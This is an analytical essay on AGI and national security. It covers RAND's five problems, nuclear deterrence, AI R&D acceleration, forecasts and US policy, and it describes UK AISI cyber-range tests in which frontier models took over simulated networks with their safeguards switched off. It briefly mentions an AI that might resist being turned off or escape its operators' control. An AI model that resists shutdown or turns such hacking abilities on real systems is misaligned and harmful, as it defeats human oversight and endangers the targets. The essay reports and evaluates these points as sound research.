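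Robot factories that build more robot factories might give the first state a decisive advantage. If their number doubled every six months, a state with a six-month lead would have twice as many as its rival; if it doubled every month, the state would have 64 times as many. The advantage therefore depends on how fast physical production can double, and nobody has yet run an industry that builds itself. The first robot factories would also have to come from ordinary suppliers, with ordinary delivery times. Aschenbrenner conceded that "many frictions" could slow things down, but he believed that a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome enough of them within a few years.

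### RAND's five problems

In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, considered a wider range of outcomes and identified five problems that AGI might cause. Mitre summarised the paper for a Senate subcommittee a month later in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of humans in the field.

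1. **Wonder weapons.** A sudden breakthrough might give one state a large first-mover advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, as countries put it to use in their armed forces and economies.
3. **Empowered non-experts.** A model might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons.
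4. **Artificial entities.** An AI might act independently on the world stage and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might itself lead to war, because states act on what they believe about a rival's progress, which may be wrong.

The dominance argument is almost entirely about wonder weapons. A systemic shift could redistribute as much power in the long run, but it would not necessarily favour the first country to reach AGI. Mitre told the senators that in past military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. He said AGI might change, for example, whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. A country with better AI could still lose power relative to its rivals if its armed forces were full of expensive equipment that had become easy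 to find.

James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why adoption takes so long in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to turn it into factories and production lines, and then into something a military can use. Each step takes thousands of small decisions, and the people making them want different things and keep information to themselves. A superintelligent adviser could help with some of this, but it could not make a procurement office, a contractor and three branches of the armed forces want the same thing. Fearon thinks AGI may matter most militarily to whoever uses it to make their arms industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on good government than on good AI.

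Mitre and Predd had two reasons not to plan for a single outcome. Mitre called the pace of progress towards AGI, and the world that would follow, uncertain and hotly debated. He also warned that reducing one risk could increase another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first would frighten rivals and make war more likely, while spreading AI quickly through the economy to benefit from a systemic shift would put it within reach of more amateurs. Mitre therefore offered the five problems as a checklist for judging a defence strategy. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly argues that policymakers should debate competing strategies because nobody can know what path AI will take. Predd and four colleagues were still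 trying to move a polarised debate towards concrete plans in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the need for a global security system stable enough to give people time to prepare for transformative AI.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. In introducing the report, CNAS (2026) said this question had received less rigorous attention than the possibility of AGI itself. The framework follows the competition through several phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it.

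A first mover would have to achieve dominance while only one side had AGI, so the length of that phase matters as much as who enters it first. The possibility that the leading country loses power also deserves more attention than it gets in the dominance argument. An AI that its operators cannot control, or a model that teaches terrorists to make weapons, might well hurt that country first because it has the most advanced systems.

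### Disarming a nuclear rival

Any state that wants to dominate Russia or China has to deal with their nuclear weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticizes discussions of military AGI for usually leaving out nuclear deterrence. It argues that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who develops it. Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, enough of which would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. A state with superintelligence would have to destroy these weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or prevent the enemy's leaders from ordering their use.

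Aschenbrenner thought all of this would probably be possible. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". That was an impressive result against conventional weapons, but at the same rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through and destroy three cities.

Fearon's chapter is the most thorough reply. He considers a successful first strike very unlikely because so many things have to go right at once. The attacker must use thousands of sensors, missiles and people to find and destroy every submarine at sea, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A single cyberattack that disabled everything together would avoid these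 compounding risks, but if it failed, it might fail everywhere. The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target, so it would never know whether an AI's estimate of success was reliable.

Defenders can also make their forces harder to find and their plans harder to predict. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors in time may be impossible for any computer, however intelligent, and that decoys make the task harder still. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go. Generals could choose their plans by tossing a coin, and no AI can predict the result without information it does not have.

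Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Traffickers smuggle large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state could not do the same with a small nuclear device.

Disrupting command looks easier, because it might require only software. But many nuclear systems are already partly cut off from outside networks, and governments could isolate them further. They could also protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Fearon also points out that the effect of disabling an enemy's communications is temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy repaired its systems.

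He accepts that AGI could defeat all these measures if it could control the minds of a country's leaders and generals, but in that case the world would have worse problems than nuclear weapons. He also thinks that people who assume AGI could have any power they can imagine should not want to race for it, since nobody could trust their own government with such power either.

His argument is weakest on timing. Many of his countermeasures, such as building more submarines, would take years, and an attacker could disarm the country before they were ready. He admits that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that restoring the balance might be expensive and dangerous. But the attacker would also need time. It would have to build millions of tiny drones before it could send them after missile launchers, and in the meantime the defender could disperse its launchers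 and send more submarines to sea.

If deterrence holds, a huge economic and military advantage matters less than it used to. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker even if it cared less about winning. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares most may win.

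For this reason he thinks neither wonder weapons nor systemic shifts are likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. He is more worried about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust on a large scale, which a lead over China would do little to prevent.

Fearon is convincing about wonder weapons but less so about systemic shifts. Nuclear weapons can protect a country from invasion, but not its exports, alliances or influence. North Korea is quite secure, but no great power would want to be in its position. AGI could also decide a smaller war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, if China got it first. He expects AGI to favour the defender overall, because an attacker has to cross open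 ground, but this is only a guess. A state could therefore gain a great deal from being first without coming close to the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition.

States may also act out of fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even when the advantage is not real. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the collection, warn that a government might attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that a country falling behind might hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automating these decisions would make deterrence harder to defeat but accidental nuclear war more likely.

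The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, published in January 2026, argues that the first-mover advantage of AGI is so large that deterrence gives way to a race, in which each side releases an unsafe system to stop the other from releasing one first. This may describe how governments would behave if they believed in such an advantage, but the paper assumes that the advantage exists, which Fearon disputes.

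### What the cyber tests show

Cyberattack depends less on factories than any other route to dominance, so it could be the first way a lead in AI turns into power. It is also the only route with good experimental evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

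AISI also estimates how long a cyber task the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

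AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. The model is given a computer that can reach the network but no network password, and has to gain control of the research systems.

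AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

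The models won by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a thousand such attacks would cost about $168,000, which any major intelligence service could afford. The results also give some support to the idea of a sudden breakthrough, because a later model succeeded every time against a network that an earlier one could not enter at all.

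The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main differences from a real attack.

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI defenders to notice the intrusion and respond.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
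- The network was small and did not use cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected machines directly.

AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human operator could improve the models' results, so the test doesn't show the most they can do.

One of the criteria for a "Critical" cyber capability in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that a model can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the Critical level. Irregular, a security company, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17%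 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

A splendid first cyber strike would have to enter thousands of different networks, including some with no connection to the internet, and stay hidden in all of them until the attack. It would then have to disable everything the enemy could use to retaliate while skilled defenders, probably with AI of their own, tried to restore it. Breaking into one company in 15 hours with nobody watching is some evidence that AI could do parts of this, but very little evidence that any state could do all of it or that it would work against nuclear forces.

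The tests are more relevant to conventional war. Fearon wrote in 2025 that a state could gain a great deal, at least for a time, if its AI could find enemy intrusions in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command networks. He did not know whether this was realistic. After Zero Energy, at least the ability to disable enemy networks looks more realistic. Fearon thought that if both sides had this combined ability, it might even discourage war slightly, since neither could be sure its own weapons would work.

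So far, no company has kept a cyber advantage for long. By 1 May 2026, within weeks of AISI's report on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that model's cyber abilities (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). AISI believes that these abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without special training, so a rival that catches up in general ability will probably catch up in hacking too. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and later tests showed a smaller gap. It cautions that open-weight models may not follow as quickly after the jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, a state with a six-month lead in AI might have only about six months before much of its cyber advantage was available to everyone.

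## Is AI research speeding itself up as fast as the argument needs?

Aschenbrenner's argument needs AI to make AI research about ten times faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that the American company Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Whether the speedup can grow from twofold to tenfold depends on how quickly researchers run out of good ideas and how much extra researchers can accomplish without extra chips.

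### The condition for a software-only explosion

In a software-only explosion, AI improves through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this can happen depends on r, the number of times software efficiency (the amount of AI work a chip can do) doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. This number quantifies what Bostrom called recalcitrance.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research a month. But each doubling also needs more research than the last, because the total research done to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, assuming the first takes four months.

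| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | almost 18 years |

At 1.2 the formula reaches infinity after about three years, as Bostrom's can when recalcitrance falls. At 0.7 progress keeps slowing down.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. An Epoch AI study of the chess program Stockfish estimated r at about 0.8. Aschenbrenner's rough figures imply an r of 2, though they leave out growth in computing power. All these estimates come from periods when people did the research, and r could fall as AI uses up the easier improvements.

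### Experiments need chips

The formula also assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. It may produce less, because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, a limit Aschenbrenner considered the most important bottleneck. If doubling the labour on the same chips raises research output by only about 40%, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, and with an r of 1.2 each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last.

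The usual answer is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. That helps less if the important results appear only in the largest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data on four leading developers. In one version of their model, labour could readily replace computing power, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best models, it could hardly do so at all.

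People who have studied Anthropic's figures disagree just as widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the company's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of around fortyfold, about ten times the gain it observed. The post guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. It estimates that the forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, implies a figure of about eight.

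### How much of the work AI does

The most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure made the news, including in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

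IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone). Work counts as "led" at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the measured work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

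Claude was grading Claude's work, so the 26% figure calls for caution. The rise within six months is harder to dismiss, unless the grading became much more generous. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Code has the same problem. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people could no longer review the code as fast as Claude produced it. In a July research note, METR (2026) tried to work out what an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output meant for research. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa, the METR researcher responsible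 for the assumptions, says others there disagree with them. They have some reason to disagree. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

Controlled trials should give a clearer answer. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update by METR (2026). The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. That result makes it hard to put much trust in what staff say about their own productivity. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's employees provided little evidence about the level of risk.

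METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but two problems weakened the results. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The trial also covered only ordinary programming, which is just part of AI research.

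### Whether the models are improving faster

Another approach is to measure what researchers produce rather than how they work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with four measures of model ability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration.

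This is weaker support for a feedback loop than it sounds. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which think at length before answering. A single change of method in 2024 could explain the steeper line, although several accelerating curves also fitted well. The gains were also in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models automatically because a computer can check the answers.

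METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better data, including benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

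The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers cannot check the most important part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

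Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since become less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of the speed-up. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments contributed. If so, some of the speed-up came from chips, and a software-only explosion would lack that part of it.

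Even a correct estimate of a twofold speedup would not show whether r is above 1. Research speeds up while AI is taking over human work, whatever the value of r, just as a factory speeds up while it installs machines. The test of r comes later, when little human work is left to replace and further gains have to come from the AI improving itself.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In August it had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was only just below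 two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These measurements are too rough for a threshold that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2. The threshold also leaves governments dependent on what a company decides to publish, a weakness that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds in nearly all the evidence on automated AI research.

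### The forecasts move to 2027

METR's assessment changed many minds within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task arriving before 2028.

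These forecasters are members of the AI Futures Project, and they had been revising their dates all year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed anything. Then METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

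The November update checks its forecast in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
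| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so if METR or Anthropic has misjudged the speed-up, several of the methods will be wrong together. Three months before the forecast in the first row, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. The group now forecasts from the few runs that happened to get this right, which is awkward because it says it does not know why the model was wrong.

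Some people outside the group also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The defence publication Defense One reported the new dates on 19 November in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026).

Tadepalli's main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the forecasts go on to AI that surpasses experts at everything. That second step may require data from the rest of the world, such as how a negotiation or a medical treatment turned out, which research inside an AI company can't supply. The lack of such data matters less for automating AI research than for the military benefits that are supposed to follow.

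In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine when society feels the effects. For instance, even if a model discovered drugs much faster, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. They want institutions to find out which of these delays they can safely shorten. Fearon made much the same point about weapons.

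They also doubt that the usual tests show how close AI is to automating research, because most use tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their own first trials, AI agents had to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is direct evidence that the agents they tested could not replace a researcher. It gives less reassurance about a research team in which people choose the questions and AI does most of the rest, which is roughly what Anthropic describes.

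### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

By December 2026 some of the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* had come due.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models outdo many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of exams and many well-specified tasks; less clear for whole jobs | Mostly right |
| Developers get past the shortage of training text | Reasoning models improved faster than their predecessors | Right |
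| Effective compute grows by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 | Training compute was on trend in mid-2025; algorithms are mostly secret | Not yet due |
| The world invests about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Four American companies planned about $650 billion of capital spending | Right, perhaps too low |
| The largest cluster uses 1 gigawatt in 2026 | Developers scheduled several sites of that size for the year | Roughly on schedule |
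| On his slower timetable, AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Right, if METR is |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by about 2027 | Claude leads 26% of the work and does none of it alone | Open |

The best public comparison of training compute is between GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10^26. That is a 25-fold increase over roughly three years, close to the half an order of magnitude a year that Aschenbrenner assumed. The spending figure is the total that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend as of early 2026, and it includes some spending on things other than AI. The evidence on power is mostly construction schedules, and a site that can draw a gigawatt may not use all of it to train one model.

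Revenue growth helps to explain why investors kept funding AI, since it gave them evidence beyond Aschenbrenner's trend lines. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

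His forecasts about inputs have therefore done well, and so has his guess that developers would find a way around the data shortage. His forecast of ten years of algorithmic progress in one matters most for the national-security argument. If half of past progress came from algorithms and half from chips, as he assumed, a 1.7-fold speed-up overall means algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. In 2024, that would have seemed a startling result for 2026. But at this rate a six-month lead is worth a little over one year of research, compared with five years at a tenfold speed-up.

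## How did the argument reach the US government in 2024 and 2025?

American officials were thinking about AGI before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ran a planning exercise from the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go. The outcomes considered ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

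In the better-documented account, the idea reached the government through a few officials who had followed the same technical trends as Aschenbrenner, and through company leaders who talked to them. It did not come from *Situational Awareness*, and what those essays added is mostly guesswork. Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media in September 2024, which shows that they had reached Donald Trump's family, but not that anyone in government acted on them.

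### The officials who believed in computing power

Ben Buchanan, an academic who studied cyber operations, joined the White House in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he attributed his views on AI to the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. The strongest evidence came from a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic. That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Research from San Francisco had influenced a future White House official four years before Aschenbrenner's essays.

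Buchanan and a few colleagues, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, spent 2021 and 2022 getting the government to restrict chip sales to China. Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" to make sense, and that officials justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking. This is probably a fair account of the official reasons. The group's private reasons may have gone further, since its members already believed that computing power would determine how capable AI became.

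Sullivan explained how he had come to his view of AI on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025. He said he had met the leaders of all the frontier developers, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical about AI. Demonstrations of language models early in his time in office impressed him more than descriptions had. He came to believe there was a distinct possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a couple of years and that policy had to allow for it, but he did not think it was certain to arrive even by 2030.

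Sullivan was much less comfortable with the idea of an intelligence explosion. He said he found it hard to grasp how recursive self-improvement would lead to a nation of geniuses in a data centre. He preferred to list concrete risks, such as a rival acquiring "wonder weapons", and thought questions about superintelligence were too hard to assess for now. He shared Aschenbrenner's urgency and concern about China, but his reasons for both did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

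### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued the nearly 40-page *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required the memorandum. *Situational Awareness* therefore did not prompt it, though people who had read the essays may have helped write it.

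The memorandum set three objectives for the United States, which were to lead the world in developing safe AI, use AI for national security, and help build international rules. The administration wrote that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating", and that without "responsible speed" the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors. It also described a "paradigm shift within the AI field" that had happened mostly outside government. Buchanan recalls that this line mattered because, when the White House asked how soon defence and intelligence officials could put the latest commercial models to work on classified networks, they would reply that they had funded AI since the 1980s.

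Some of the administration's orders resemble Aschenbrenner's proposals. It told White House staff to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines, and gave intelligence agencies 180 days to find the points where a foreign power could disrupt the AI supply chain. It also wanted to protect "critical technical artifacts", which include model weights and anything else that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate. But these proposals were common by 2024, and the administration also wanted to bring in more foreign AI experts, which fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's plan for vetted staff working in sealed rooms.

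The memorandum comes closest to discussing an intelligence explosion in a list of tests. It told the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities. The administration treated self-improving AI as a risk to measure and did not present it as something the country should race to build.

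In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner had written of a "decisive military advantage". The memorandum's statement of policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it warns of losing a technological edge. The classified annex may have gone further, since it dealt with what rivals might do with AI.

Biden's officials had little time to carry any of this out. The 180-day deadlines fell in April 2025, three months after they left office. That summer, Sullivan said the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum.

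### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave the clearest official version of the race argument on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

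Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. By treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, the Commission skipped the takeoff from one to the other, which Aschenbrenner had defended over a whole chapter.

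The recommendation contains no date, budget or evidence that China had a programme of its own. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out that it was ahead. He said that being first mattered and that the way to do it was through contracts with industry, as in the Apollo programme. When the report came out, another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries which first exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power.

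Kuiken's assumption is a sensible reason to watch China closely but a weak reason for a crash programme, because one could assume a surprise in any technology and justify a Manhattan Project for each. The Commission may have had better evidence than its members offered in public. It heard 59 expert witnesses that year and received classified briefings.

Critics pointed out that none of the recommendations dealt with AI safety. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. This did not address whether either government could control it, though he accepted that there were risks along the way.

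All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, and it also covers Taiwan, the Middle East and cheap imports. The Commission can only advise. Congress did not create the programme in 2025, and no one with power over the budget had promised to. Even so, a bipartisan official body had explicitly called for a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as a sign that a race narrative had taken hold in the United States. An analyst in Beijing could easily have read it as a statement of American intentions.

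### What departing officials said

On 13 January 2025 a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to American security. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reported that he called China or Russia the easy answer and talked about the speed of AI instead. A few days later he telephoned two journalists with a longer warning, which they published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said that, unlike with nuclear weapons or space technology, private companies were developing AI outside government and its security clearances, so the government and the companies would need a new relationship. He would not say whether this should mean regulation and some support or "something more ambitious", because people he respected were still working on it.

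According to the same article, senior Biden officials were unusually blunt in private, and every decision served to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The article's phrase "Nothing else matters" is the journalists' summary of what unnamed people told them, so it should not carry much weight as a quotation. Sullivan himself wanted Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping, which is hard to reconcile with caring only about the race.

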